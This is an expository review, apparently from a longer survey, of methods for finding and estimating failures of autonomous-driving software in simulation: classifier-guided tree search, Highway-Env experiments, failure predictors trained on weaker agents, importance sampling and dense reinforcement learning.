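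The compounding should be milder on a highway, where a search that wastes five steps in a traffic jam can still cause a crash later. The simulator detects collisions, so a classifier error cannot create a false crash, but it can waste simulation time and bias the solver towards crashes that follow a long stretch of falsely high scores. Scoring a dangerous situation as safe may be more harmful, because the solver is then less likely to explore it and the tester may never learn of the failures there. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025) describes a similar effect in mathematical reasoning, where unreliable scores can keep a tree search in one branch and leave good paths unexplored.

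A longer search does not necessarily help. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared a search guided by a learned scorer with simply generating many complete solutions. The guided search was better at first but fell behind as the number of attempts grew, because the scorer kept rejecting valid paths. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) found that guided search stayed competitive on the kind of mathematics problem its scorer had trained on, but got worse on two other sets of problems as the search budget grew. For a driving test, this suggests that the classifier is least reliable on the unfamiliar failures that a tester most wants to find, although neither study involves driving.

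A robotics experiment shows how easily such errors escape notice. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a learned model to score each attempt from camera images. Training raised the success rate from 17% to about 27%, but it also raised the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened the wrong drawer, from 14% to about 25%. When the researchers instead rewarded the robot for actually completing the task, as measured by the simulator, the success rate rose at least as much and wrong-drawer failures barely changed.

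The scoring model had looked accurate because it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But in most failures the robot achieved little, and these are easy to recognize. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the model scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Wrong-drawer failures scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts. Luo and colleagues explain that training makes a type of outcome more common when its average score is higher than that of the outcomes it can replace, even if true successes score higher still.

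This yields a test that a researcher can run before training. Luo and colleagues let the untrained robot make a few hundred attempts, labelled each outcome, and compared the average scores. In all nine of their studies, including two in which they made the prediction after training, the test correctly predicted whether the unwanted outcome would increase. A driving tester could do something similar by running the search briefly without the classifier and having people label the states. If harmless traffic jams average a score of 0.6 and all states together average 0.25, the classifier will probably steer the search towards traffic jams. The rule is exact only for optimization that keeps the new behaviour close to the old, so for a tree search it is a warning sign rather than a guarantee.

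### How far the variance protects the search

Du and Driggs-Campbell's reward gives the classifier less weight when the variance across its passes rises, which should happen when the classifier is unsure. This guards against errors only if the passes disagree about the states that the classifier gets wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that disagreement among scorers cannot reveal an error they all share. Their scorers are separate AI models that grade text, but the same reasoning applies to repeated passes through one network, since all the passes depend on the same labels. If the labellers called every short gap dangerous, each pass would give the traffic jam a high score. The variance would then be close to zero, and the classifier would have almost full weight.

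More passes would not solve this. When the errors of *J* scorers have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth only

*J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)ρ)

independent scorers. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 passes are worth about two. They give a more precise value for the network's average score, but the average itself can still be wrong.

A Bayesian network can also be confidently wrong about inputs chosen to mislead it. Feng and colleagues attacked several types of Bayesian image classifier by making small changes to the images. Simple attacks defeated all of them, and the networks' uncertainty did not reliably reveal the altered images. These attacks used detailed knowledge of the network to adjust each image, whereas the solver receives only a reward and can choose only among ordinary manoeuvres. The solver has less freedom to find such errors, but it tries many combinations of manoeuvres and favours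 those with high scores.

Even when the variance does rise, the reward hardly changes. In the worked example, increasing the variance from 0.02 to 0.10 lowers the reward only from 15.88 to 15.40. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a stronger alternative, which subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the learned reward. Subtracting 20 times the standard deviation from βμ would lower the reward from 13.2 to 9.7 for the same change in variance.

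That would discourage the solver from exploiting doubtful scores, but it would also discourage it from exploring unfamiliar traffic, where new kinds of failure are most likely. Joo and Klabjan offer a compromise for their mathematics programs, which is to keep a group of high-scoring candidates at each step that differ from one another, so that one error is less likely to affect the whole group. This did better than the methods they compared it with in 14 of 16 settings. A tester could also have people label the highest-scoring states after each search and then retrain the classifier. This would correct errors that all the passes share, unless the labellers repeated them.

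## The highway experiment and its results

Du and Driggs-Campbell tested the classifier reward on a car driven by a neural network and compared the resulting crashes with those from two simpler rewards. They presented the study at ICRA, a robotics conference, in 2021, the date later papers use, and posted it online in 2023.

### A learned driver among 40 vehicles

The tests took place in Highway-Env, a freely available traffic simulator, on a straight three-lane road with 40 vehicles travelling at various speeds. The simulator gives the driving software exact positions and velocities, so the software doesn't have to interpret camera images.

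The system under test is a *deep Q-network*, a neural network that estimates a Q-value for each of the five manoeuvres, and the car carries out the one with the highest value. The researchers trained the network in the same simulator to drive fast without colliding.

At each step the network receives the positions and velocities of the five nearest vehicles, but the solver controls the nearest eight. The network therefore receives no data on three of these cars until they come closer. If one of them speeds up, swerves in and causes a crash, the crash exposes a real weakness, but the cause may be the network's limited input rather than how it makes decisions.

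The solver is a tree search, as in the aircraft tests. The three versions handle the end of a run in the same way and differ only in the rewards they give before then.

| Search | Reward for each step before the end |
|---|---|
| Heuristic | Distance to the nearest car ahead in the same lane |
| Q-value | Gap between the driver's best and average Q-values |
| Classifier | Danger score learned from human labels, with a small contribution from the heuristic |

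For every crash, the researchers calculated the share of time steps that were unsafe under RSS. None of the three rewards includes RSS, so the search did not directly optimize this share.

The reported results do not include how often the network crashes in ordinary traffic, which would show how hard its failures are to find. Some driving programs crash in Highway-Env without any search. *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey et al., 2025) reports that a conventional planning program collided with other vehicles there when run from five random starting points. If the deep Q-network crashes as readily, random traffic would produce many failures, and the search would mainly select among them.

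### Little gain from the driver's own Q-values

The Q-value search found crashes with slightly more unsafe driving than the heuristic search did. With both rewards, the distribution of the share of unsafe steps per crash had two peaks, in nearly the same places.

Du and Driggs-Campbell conclude that the driver's Q-values are not enough to find much more dangerous driving than a distance heuristic does. The driver may strongly prefer one or two manoeuvres in many states, but it drives dangerously in some states where it has no such preference. This is consistent with the earlier examples of the safely boxed-in car and the unavoidable crash.

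### More unsafe driving with the classifier

The researchers compared the classifier and heuristic rewards from the same two starting configurations. In one configuration, the crashes formed a single peak. Unsafe driving made up 21% of the steps in the median crash from the heuristic search and 32% in the median crash from the classifier search.

In the other configuration, the distribution had more than one peak, and the classifier shifted the peaks towards more unsafe driving. The researchers give no median for this configuration, and a median would describe it poorly because it could fall between two peaks, where there are few crashes. In both configurations, the crash with the largest share of unsafe steps came from the classifier search.

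The researchers also trained classifiers on labelled sets of increasing size and ran a search with each. Performance levelled off at a number of labels that they call "reasonably tractable" but don't give in the text. The plateau suggests that more labels of the same kind would add little. The classifier may still miss some kinds of danger, because a larger set from the same sources can have the same gaps.

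### Run length and the missing minus sign

The percentage of unsafe steps depends on the length of the run as well as on the driving. Eight unsafe steps make up 20% of a 40-step run but 32% of a 25-step run. The researchers do not report how long the runs lasted, and the rewards could easily have led to runs of different lengths.

The minus sign that is probably missing from the printed heuristic could also affect this comparison. If the program really added the distance, the heuristic search favoured crashes with plenty of room in front of the car. Those crashes would contain fewer RSS violations than crashes found with a properly designed heuristic, and the classifier's lead would be partly an artefact. The researchers say the heuristic suits RSS because both concern the gap ahead, so they evidently meant to reward small gaps.

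If the program did subtract the distance, the heuristic solver was penalised at nearly every step, which favoured an early crash. The classifier reward favours a late one. In an early crash, the dangerous moments just before impact take up a larger share of the run, which would raise the heuristic's percentage. The classifier's lead would then be more impressive than it looks. The paper gives neither the run lengths nor a link to the code, either of which would settle the question.

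### Tailgating and cutting in

Du and Driggs-Campbell also describe one crash from each search, taken from a peak of its distribution so that it would be typical.

| Search | Dangerous driving in the example |
|---|---|
| Heuristic | The car follows another too closely at high speed, and changes lanes into too small a gap behind another car |
| Q-value | The car makes three unsafe lane changes, two of which force another vehicle to brake abruptly |
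| Classifier | The car follows too closely and also cuts in front of others, with more dangerous moments, higher speeds and smaller gaps |

These examples are useful because they show the ego vehicle itself driving badly, unlike the crosswalk failures, in which a pedestrian approached a stopped car. An engineer could try to correct a car that cuts in, for instance by penalizing cutting in more heavily during training.

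But three runs cannot show that one reward finds more kinds of bad driving than another. The Q-value example also apparently had a different starting configuration from the other two. It comes from an experiment in which the heuristic search produced two peaks, while the heuristic and classifier examples come from the configuration with a single peak. The different behaviour may therefore reflect different traffic around the car.

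### How independent a check RSS provides

The researchers point out that RSS should favour the heuristic, since both use the distance to the vehicle ahead, yet the classifier still did better. This argument is fair if the heuristic had the right sign, but RSS also accounts for speed, which the heuristic ignores. With a one-second response, gentle acceleration during that second and braking at 0.7g, two cars need a gap of about 12 metres when both travel at 10 metres per second, and about 35 metres at 30 metres per second. The heuristic gives a 20-metre gap the same score in both cases, although that gap is safe only at the lower speed.

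The classifier receives velocities as well as positions, so it could beat the heuristic on RSS simply by taking speed into account. A programmer could do the same with one line of code that divides the gap by the car's speed. The experiment doesn't include such a heuristic, so it cannot show whether the improvement required human judgement.

The experiment also omits the most obvious baseline, a search rewarded directly for improper driving under RSS, which Corso, Du, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer had introduced two years earlier. A tester who wants crashes with many RSS violations could use that reward without paying anyone to label states. Human labels are worth paying for if people notice dangers that RSS misses, such as two drivers who have both just decided to move into the same gap. RSS cannot measure that advantage, because it counts such a state as unsafe only once the state is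 unsafe by its own formulas.

It is also unclear what the percentages count, because the researchers refer both to states that are unsafe under RSS and to "improper response", which RSS defines separately. A car that swerves in just ahead makes the situation dangerous even if the ego vehicle then brakes properly. An increase in improper responses would reflect the ego vehicle's own driving, but a search could produce more dangerous situations by making the surrounding traffic drive worse, since the solver incurs no penalty for improbable manoeuvres. Both percentages also depend on the response time and braking limits used, which the researchers do not give.

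### People's judgements of the failures

In a separate comparison, people labelled every state in the failures from the heuristic and classifier searches as safe or unsafe. They labelled more of the driving unsafe in the failures from the classifier search. This result is partly circular and was to be expected because, as the researchers acknowledge, the classifier search had optimized for driving that people would label unsafe.

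The comparison suggests that the classifier's scores remained informative in the states the search reached. If the solver had exploited the classifier's errors on a large scale, for example by creating slow traffic jams, people would have labelled many of those states safe, but they did not.

This evidence depends on careful labelling. As with the training labels, the researchers do not report how many people did the labelling or how often they agreed. They also do not say whether the labellers knew which search had produced each run. Labellers who knew might have been more likely to call a borderline state dangerous if the run came from the classifier search. Hiding the source of each run would have prevented this bias with almost no effort.

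The share of dangerous states also varied more from run to run with the classifier. The researchers interpret this as a sign of more diverse failures, but the share can vary even when the cause stays the same. For example, a car might follow too closely for 10 of 40 steps in one run and 30 of 40 in another. The share would differ by 50 percentage points even though the flaw is the same. Grouping the failures by the events that led to them, as Humeniuk and colleagues later did, would have tested the claim more directly.

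### Few starting points and no count of failures

The paper contains no significance tests. A test that treated every crash as a separate observation would overstate the evidence, because a tree search keeps returning to branches that have worked and so produces many variations on the same crash. Hundreds of crashes from one search may come from a handful of situations.

A more cautious test would treat each starting configuration as one observation. If the classifier made no difference, the results from each configuration would favour it about half the time, and the results from both would favour it about one time in four. With five configurations, the chance of all five favouring it would be about one in 32. The researchers do not say how they chose the two configurations or whether they repeated the searches with different random numbers.

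The graphs show the *proportion* of crashes at each level of unsafe driving, but the paper does not give the number of crashes each search found. Those numbers could change the conclusion for a tester with a limited computing budget. Suppose the heuristic search finds 100 crashes and the classifier search finds 30, and that unsafe driving occupies more than 32% of the steps in 20 of the heuristic search's crashes and 15 of the classifier search's. The classifier search has the higher median, but the heuristic search has found more of the crashes the tester wants.

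The results do not show how likely the crashes are. The reward does not account for probability, and the researchers did not check the runs against recorded traffic.

The assumption that a failure is more informative when the car drives badly for longer is open to question. It seems reasonable for a habit such as tailgating, but a car that drives perfectly for 39 steps and then pulls out in front of a truck also has a serious fault, even though only 2.5% of the run counts as unsafe. The researchers did not test the assumption, which they could have done by retraining the driver on the failures from each search and comparing how often the retrained versions crashed.

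Finally, the results come from a single driver in a simple simulator. The labels came from that driver's runs, so the classifier learned mostly about the situations that this driver gets into. A more cautious driver might rarely tailgate but might hesitate halfway through a lane change, and the labelled examples might not cover that. The experiment does not show whether a classifier remains useful after the software changes. If people have to label thousands of new states for every release, a hand-written heuristic becomes more attractive, even if the crashes it finds are somewhat less informative.

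### Later work

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment. The researchers turned to related problems. *Autonomous system safety* (Du, 2023), a doctoral dissertation that Driggs-Campbell supervised, moves on from searching for failures to comparing two driving policies. It uses a similar adaptive search to build short summaries that contrast how the policies behave, which is closer to Huang and colleagues' original use of critical states.

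Driggs-Campbell's laboratory used Highway-Env again to test large language models as drivers. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the traffic to the model in words and ask it to choose one of the same five manoeuvres. Their tree search freezes the simulation at one moment and changes the description rather than controlling the other cars. For example, it can leave out the vehicles' speeds, add sensor noise or reorder the details. There are 240 combinations of changes. Asking for five answers to every combination at 20 moments would take 24,000 queries and could cost more than 100 dollars, so the search concentrates on the changes that affect the model most.

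The reward in these tests needs no human labels. One version uses the driver's reward from the simulator, and two others measure how much the model's answers vary. One of these two, *action diversity*, subtracts each manoeuvre's share of the answers from 1, multiplies the five results together, and rescales the product to between 0 and 1. Five identical answers score 0, and a three-to-two split scores 0.73. A high score suggests uncertainty in the model's choice, but the car may not be in danger. For example, three answers of "accelerate" and two of "carry on" would score 0.73 even on an empty road. The Q-value gap has a similar weakness.

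In *Cost-aware Discovery of Contextual Failures using Bayesian Active Learning*, Parashar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use expert feedback to build a probabilistic model of where failures occur, then refine it with further feedback as the search goes on. Du and Driggs-Campbell trained their classifier before the search, so it could not learn from new kinds of failure that the search discovered. Repeated feedback addresses this problem but requires experts to remain available throughout. Parashar, Zhang and colleagues tested their method on driving and on robots that handle objects. The project's website (Parashar, 2025) provides code for reproducing the results in CARLA, a driving simulator. Because the method is different, these results neither confirm nor contradict those of the highway experiment.

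Other papers cite the 2021 paper without testing its method, including *CORTEX-AVD* (2025), which presents a framework for testing autonomous vehicles in unusual situations. The closest later experiment is by Trinh and colleagues, who also used Highway-Env with 40 vehicles and the same five manoeuvres, but with four lanes and a different driver and solver. They object that the classifier needs labelled data, which may not always be available, and they use a reward that needs none. However, they compared this reward only with the one from the original crosswalk study, so their results don't show that it works better than the classifier. They have published their code, so a researcher with labelled states could add the classifier reward and compare the two on the same driver.

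## Predictors trained on recorded failures

A simulator records whether each run ends in a collision, so a tester can train a model on those outcomes instead of on human labels, which cost money and vary between labelers. Such a *failure predictor* estimates the probability of failure from a state or a starting condition. It can also learn weaknesses that an onlooker would miss, because a scene that looks safe counts as dangerous if the software keeps crashing there. However, the predictor needs failures to learn from, and good driving software produces very few.

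### Two measurements and two bell curves

In *Predictive Risk for Efficient Black-Box Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Moss (2021) built a very simple predictor for a class project at Stanford University. In the test scenario, a car that follows the Intelligent Driver Model approaches a stopped vehicle from behind on a three-lane highway, and the solver adds errors to the positions the car perceives. Moss first did 1,000 runs of ordinary adaptive stress testing. He then trained the predictor on two measurements from the end of each run, the distance between the vehicles and the closing rate (how much that distance shrank in the last time step), with a label for whether the run ended in a collision.

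Moss then used *Gaussian discriminant analysis*, which fits one two-dimensional bell curve to the measurements from failures and another to the rest. A new pair of measurements counts as a failure if it fits the failure curve better. The linear version of the method gives both curves the same spread. The quadratic version lets the spreads differ, which suits these data because the failures lie closer together. Its score is

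δ = (M₀² + ln |Σ₀|) − (M₁² + ln |Σ₁|),

where M₀ and M₁ are the Mahalanobis distances from the centres of the non-failures and the failures, and |Σ₀| and |Σ₁| measure how widely each group spreads. A positive score predicts a failure. Bayes' rule turns the score into a probability:

P(failure) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π)/π) e^(−δ/2)),

where π is the share of all runs that fail.

Suppose harmless runs end with an average distance of 6 metres between the vehicles' centres and an average closing rate of 0.1 metres per step, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Failures end at averages of 4.2 metres and 0.4 metres per step, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. A new state has a distance of 4.5 metres and a closing rate of 0.3. Then M₀² is 1.5² + 2² = 6.25 and M₁² is 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5. The spread terms are −4.61 and −6.44, so δ is about 5.6. If half of all runs fail, the probability of failure is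 94%. If 0.4% fail, it is 6%. Moss assumes half fail, which inflates the probabilities as training on balanced data does.

Moss adds the score δ, rather than the probability, to the standard reward. This raises the solver's reward when the measurements resemble those of past failures and lowers it when they don't. Moss tested this with larger and smaller position errors, and compared it with a *support-vector machine*, a classifier that draws a boundary between two groups and returns only a plus or a minus. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision, averaged over ten repetitions of 1,000 runs.

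| Addition to the reward | Larger errors | Smaller errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 0.4% |
| Plus or minus 10,000 at random | 21% | 0.2% |
| Linear score | 58% | 15% |
| Quadratic score | 64% | 13% |
| Support-vector machine, scaled by 10,000 | 64% | 13% |

With the smaller errors, Moss trained the predictor on three failures, the minimum for this method because a two-dimensional bell curve fitted to two points has no width in one direction. The predictors still raised the failure rate about thirtyfold, but the results varied widely across the ten repetitions. For the quadratic score, the average was 13% with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, so some repetitions must have found few failures. The best crashes were no less likely than those from the standard search.

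The quadratic predictor correctly classified 98.6% of runs with the larger errors and 99.7% of runs with the smaller ones. High accuracy is easy to reach here because the distance at the end of a run almost determines whether the vehicles have collided, so the predictor mostly recognises crashes that have already happened. It may still help the solver by scoring at each step how closely the run resembles a crash, whereas the standard reward gives the miss distance only at the end. But a hand-written score based on distance and closing rate could do the same, and the experiment does not include one.

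*Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (Moss, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes such a score from a wider Stanford project sponsored by the insurer Allstate. It adds the closing rate to the reward without using a classifier. Over a whole run, the closing rates add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, because the intermediate distances cancel. All crashes end at nearly the same distance, so this addition gives the solver feedback at every step but barely changes which crash scores highest. Moss's δ doesn't cancel. If the solver receives it at every step, a run can gain reward while the vehicles stay close together, and a less likely crash may outrank a more likely one.

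The same project also used a neural network to replace the random moves that complete each run in a tree search. The network learns to choose moves that lead towards failures, using only the distance and closing rate, so the driving software remains a black box.

Moss's failure curve can also be used to estimate the severity of crashes, because it describes how fast the vehicles were closing when they collided. Insurers care about severity as well as frequency, and they often use the *conditional value at risk*, which is the average severity of the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. The curve's estimates of this figure differed from the recorded crashes by an average of 0.14% for the larger position errors and 8.7% for the smaller ones, where there were far fewer failures to fit it to.

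### Learning from weaker versions

Three failures can be enough for a model with two inputs, but one that takes in the shape of a road or the positions of many vehicles needs far more. Uesato and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated humanoid that has to stay standing. After about 300,000 training attempts, the final version fell once every 110,000 attempts. Collecting 100 falls would take 11 million attempts, about 37 times as many as the training.

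Their solution is to train the predictor on earlier versions of the same agent. A half-trained agent fails often, and the training process has already recorded those failures, so collecting them takes no extra work. The predictor is a neural network that takes in the starting condition *x* and a description θ of the version that was running. θ includes how far training had progressed and, for some agents, how much randomness the agent was adding to its actions. To test the final agent, the researchers set θ to the final version and use the predictor to estimate whether it would fail from new starting conditions.

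The method works best if the failure probability is a product *g*(*x*) × *h*(θ), where *g*(*x*) is the difficulty of situation *x* and *h*(θ) is the weakness of agent version θ. Suppose an early version of a racing agent crashes on 20% of tracks with a hairpin bend and 2% of tracks without one, and the final version crashes on 0.02% and 0.002%. Hairpins make a crash ten times as likely for both versions. The predictor can learn that ratio from the early version with a thousandth of the runs the final version would need. It will probably estimate the final version's overall failure rate badly, but this error multiplies every prediction by the same factor, so the ranking of the tracks doesn't change.

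To search for failures, the program draws a batch of random starting conditions, picks the one with the highest predicted failure probability, and runs the agent on it. If the agent survives, the program draws a new batch so that it doesn't keep testing a condition whose failure probability the predictor overestimates. In the racing simulator, where the starting condition is the shape of the track, the median agent failed after an average of 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing.

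| | Racing | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Time to find a failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to find a failure, with predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |

Including the time to train the predictor, the search was 27 times faster for racing and 61 times faster for standing. These speedups are much smaller than the reductions in episodes. A tester who needs many failures would benefit more, because the predictor only has to be trained once.

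Uesato and colleagues also tried repeating the starting conditions on which the agent had failed during training. In the standing task, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure. But one agent had learned to handle every condition on the list, so the search had to fall back on random testing. In the racing task, few of the training tracks could occur in the test, and none of those caused a crash. The predictor did better because it could recognise new conditions that resembled the old failures.

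This search sets only the conditions at the start of a run, such as a track with a hairpin, and cannot change anything afterward. The solver in adaptive stress testing can act during the run, for example by making a truck brake at the worst possible moment.

### Recovering the true failure rate

Importance sampling recovers the failure rate in normal traffic from deliberately dangerous tests by giving each run a weight. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of a situation in normal traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test, the weight is

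W(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*).

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs divided by the total number of runs. On average, this estimate equals the true rate for any choice of *q*, provided that the test can reach every situation in which the software might fail.

Suppose that another car cuts in sharply in 1% of runs in normal traffic, and the autonomous vehicle crashes in 1% of those. In all other runs, it crashes once per million runs. The true crash rate is then about 101 per million runs. A random test of 10,000 runs would produce about one crash on average, and none about 36% of the time.

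Now suppose that half of the 10,000 test runs include a cut-in. This makes cut-ins 50 times as common as in normal traffic, so each run with a cut-in has a weight of 0.02. These 5,000 runs produce about 50 crashes, which add up to 50 × 0.02 = 1. The other runs have a weight of 1.98 but almost never crash, and contribute 0.01 on average. The estimate is 1.01/10,000, which is the true rate. It is more precise because it is based on about 50 crashes instead of one. Random testing would need about 25 times as many runs to achieve the same variance.

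The 50% share was not arbitrary. Uesato and colleagues prove that the variance is lowest when

*q*(*x*) is proportional to *p*(*x*) × √*f*(*x*),

where *f*(*x*) is the probability of failure in that situation. For cut-ins this is 0.01 × √0.01 = 0.001, and for everything else it is 0.99 × √0.000001 = 0.00099, so the two should get almost equal shares. To draw such a sample, the program generates situations from normal traffic and keeps each with a probability of √*f*(*x*). It discards most of them, but this is cheap because it runs the simulator only on those it keeps.

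Testing situations in proportion to the square root of the failure probability keeps enough ordinary runs in the test to prevent rare but very large overestimates. If situations were tested in proportion to the failure probability itself, 99% of the runs in the example would include a cut-in, and each of the remaining runs would have a weight of about 100. Most tests would give a good estimate, but about one in 10,000 would include an ordinary crash, and its estimate would be a hundred times too high. On average, the variance would be exactly the same as for random testing.

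The true failure probabilities are unknown, so Uesato and colleagues use the predictor's estimates. In the racing simulator, they needed 750 runs to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For standing, the figures were 15,000 and 510,000. In racing, the predictor cut the number of runs needed to find one failure by a factor of about 200, but cut the number needed to estimate the rate by a factor of only about 15. The reduction is smaller for estimation because a reliable estimate requires runs from every kind of failure that contributes much to the total, while a single weak spot is enough to find one failure.

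They also used the estimates to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of the standing agent. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen with the predictor was at least three times as robust as the one random testing would have selected.

### If strong and weak versions fail differently

The approach assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is insufficient if the failures look nothing alike. For example, a half-trained racing agent may crash mainly in hairpins, while the final agent takes hairpins perfectly but loses control over a crest at high speed. The early agent never drove fast enough to lose control there, so the predictor would score crests as safe.

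Such an error can make a dangerous system look safer than it is. Suppose that merging trucks are also present in 1% of runs in the highway example and cause a crash in 1% of those, which doubles the true rate to about 0.0002. If the predicted failure probability for these runs is one in 100 million, the square-root rule assigns them about five of the 10,000 test runs. There is a 95% chance that none of the five ends in a crash, in which case the estimate is about half the true rate. Testers normally run the test once, so they would probably get this low estimate. The method is still correct on average, because in the other 5% of tests a truck crash with a weight of about 20 raises the estimate far above the true rate.

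The researchers list several safeguards. A predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates failure probabilities, so it is less likely to miss a dangerous situation. For the standing task, they use a predictor that gives higher probabilities to conditions unlike its training examples. They also replace the square root with an adjustable power, and a smaller power brings the test closer to random sampling.

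Finally, they suggest running a random test in parallel and using its estimate if it finds at least several failures. The procedure then takes at most twice as long as random testing alone. This limits the time lost to a bad predictor, but the tester can still miss a rare failure because random tests rarely find one.

### Keeping only the critical moments

On a busy road, the vehicles' starting positions are a poor predictor of how a long drive will end, so a tester also needs to control what the surrounding vehicles do along the way. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues train a neural network to control them in a way that still allows an estimate of the true crash rate. The study was on the cover of *Nature* on 23 March 2023, according to CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023).

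Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble with this task because nearly every moment of driving is irrelevant to a crash. Feng and colleagues call a state *uncritical* if no manoeuvre by the surrounding vehicles changes the expected outcome, such as the probability of a crash, and *critical* if at least one does. Huang and colleagues also defined critical states by differences between Q-values, but they used the robot's own Q-values, whereas Feng and colleagues used those of the surrounding traffic.

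*Dense reinforcement learning* removes the uncritical states from the training data and connects each critical state directly to the next. In one crash from the study, a car cuts in and forces the ego vehicle to brake. After 2.8 seconds, a second car changes lanes and causes the collision. The simulator advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, so 28 uncritical steps separate the two manoeuvres. Ordinary training would have to pass the reward for the crash back through all 28, and the network's estimates for those steps are mostly noise. Dense training passes the reward directly from the lane change to the cut-in. The program discards any run that contains no critical states.

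Feng and colleagues prove that leaving out so much data does not bias training, because the average adjustment at each step stays the same. Each step adjusts the probabilities of the manoeuvres according to how well they turned out. In an uncritical state, every manoeuvre has the same expected outcome. The probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others, and over many runs the adjustments from that state cancel out, adding only random variation. If the variation is about the same size in every state, which Feng and colleagues expect early in training, the variance of the adjustments falls at least in proportion to the share of states removed.

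In practice, nobody knows exactly which states are critical, so the researchers roughly estimate the chance of a crash within a short time, such as one second, and deliberately err on the high side. The proof requires that the states they keep include all the critical ones. A short time horizon could miss some, for example if a car closes off an escape route three seconds before the danger arises.

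In a first experiment, the network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the ego vehicle on a three-lane highway and received a reward of 20 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Each vehicle could choose from 33 manoeuvres every 0.1 seconds, giving about 1.4 trillion combinations per step. Dense training discarded 80.5% of the runs entirely and 99.3% of all steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, whereas an otherwise identical network trained on all the data made no progress. In one of these crashes, three cars closed in on the ego vehicle together. This suggests that a solver can learn from a reward for crashes alone, without danger scores like those of Du and Driggs-Campbell, once the uninformative steps are removed.

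### Traffic that is dangerous at selected moments

To estimate a crash rate, the network must cause crashes in a way that importance sampling can correct for. The weight of a run is the product of the weights of all its steps, so it can become extremely large or small. If a test doubled the probability of every manoeuvre that eight vehicles made over 20 steps, the weight would be 1/2^160, or about 10^−48. Feng and colleagues therefore let all vehicles follow a traffic model built from recorded driving. At each step, the network sets only the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre.

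The reward comes directly from the variance of the estimate. A run without a crash scores zero, and a crash gets a penalty that grows with its weight. A crash has a large weight if it is much more common in normal traffic than in the test, so the network learns to produce more of the crashes that are common in normal traffic.

This reward can fail if the network learns from tests run under its own current policy, because the network can then avoid the penalty for a heavily weighted crash by never causing that crash again. When Feng and colleagues trained the network this way, it caused more and more crashes but underestimated the true crash rate. They solved the problem by collecting the training data with a fixed policy, in which the most threatening vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre with 1% probability at each step.

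The table shows how many tests they needed for a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30% around the crash rate.

| Simulated road | Normal traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m per test | 190,000,000 | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 4 km | 9,400,000 | 4,500 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1,700,000 | 1,800 | 940 times |
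| Roundabout in Germany | 8,910,000 | 3,760 | 2,370 times |

On the two-lane highway, the vehicle crashed in 1 of every 6.3 million tests in normal traffic and 1 of every 310 in the trained traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the test, both in total and for each type of crash. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the trained traffic, but the test was only 2,100 times as fast, because crashes with unequal weights carry less information than the same number with equal weights.

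These speed-ups cover only the tests, not the training of the network, which used a cluster with 500 processor cores. The researchers did not have to repeat the training for every vehicle. They tested a second driving model with the same trained traffic, unadjusted, about 1,000 times faster than with normal traffic.

### Real cars among virtual traffic

Feng and colleagues also tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two test tracks in Michigan. The car drove alone on the track while a simulator sent it the positions of virtual vehicles by radio. It braked and steered as if they were there, and a collision with one did no damage. The researchers reached the same precision after 156 tests on a highway loop and 117 on an urban course. They calculate that normal traffic would have required 25 million and 21 million tests, more than 100,000 times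 as many.

The small number of track tests implies that the car crashed into a virtual vehicle at least once in every six or so tests, far more often than in the highway simulations. The two rates are not comparable because they come from different traffic models. With the original model, the researchers would have needed around 10,000 laps, which was too many for a university group, so they switched to a simplified model based on the Intelligent Driver Model with added randomness. The track tests show that the method works with a real car, but their crash rate applies to the simplified traffic and not to Michigan's roads.

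The car also received the virtual vehicles' positions directly, so its sensors did not have to detect them. The tests therefore covered the car's decisions and physical response, but not errors in perception.

### When the predictor does not fit the vehicle

To estimate which moments are critical, a tester needs to predict roughly how the vehicle under test will react. For a black box, the tester has to use a *surrogate*, a stand-in driving model whose behaviour is known. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) simulated a vehicle overtaking two others when the nearer one may pull out to overtake as well. When they tested an ordinary driver model with a more cautious surrogate, the estimated crash rate did not converge to the true one. The cautious surrogate avoids situations in which the ordinary driver crashes, so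 the test rarely included them.

Yang and colleagues therefore combine three surrogates with normal, aggressive and cautious driving styles. They count a state as critical if at least one surrogate predicts a nonzero chance of a crash from it. With equal weights, the estimates converged for all three vehicles they tested. They then adjust the weights to each vehicle by running tests where the surrogates' predictions differ most from what the vehicle has done so far.

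| Vehicle | Tests in normal traffic | Equal shares | Adjusted shares | Saving from adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123,000,000 | 4,460,000 | 2,780,000 | 38% |
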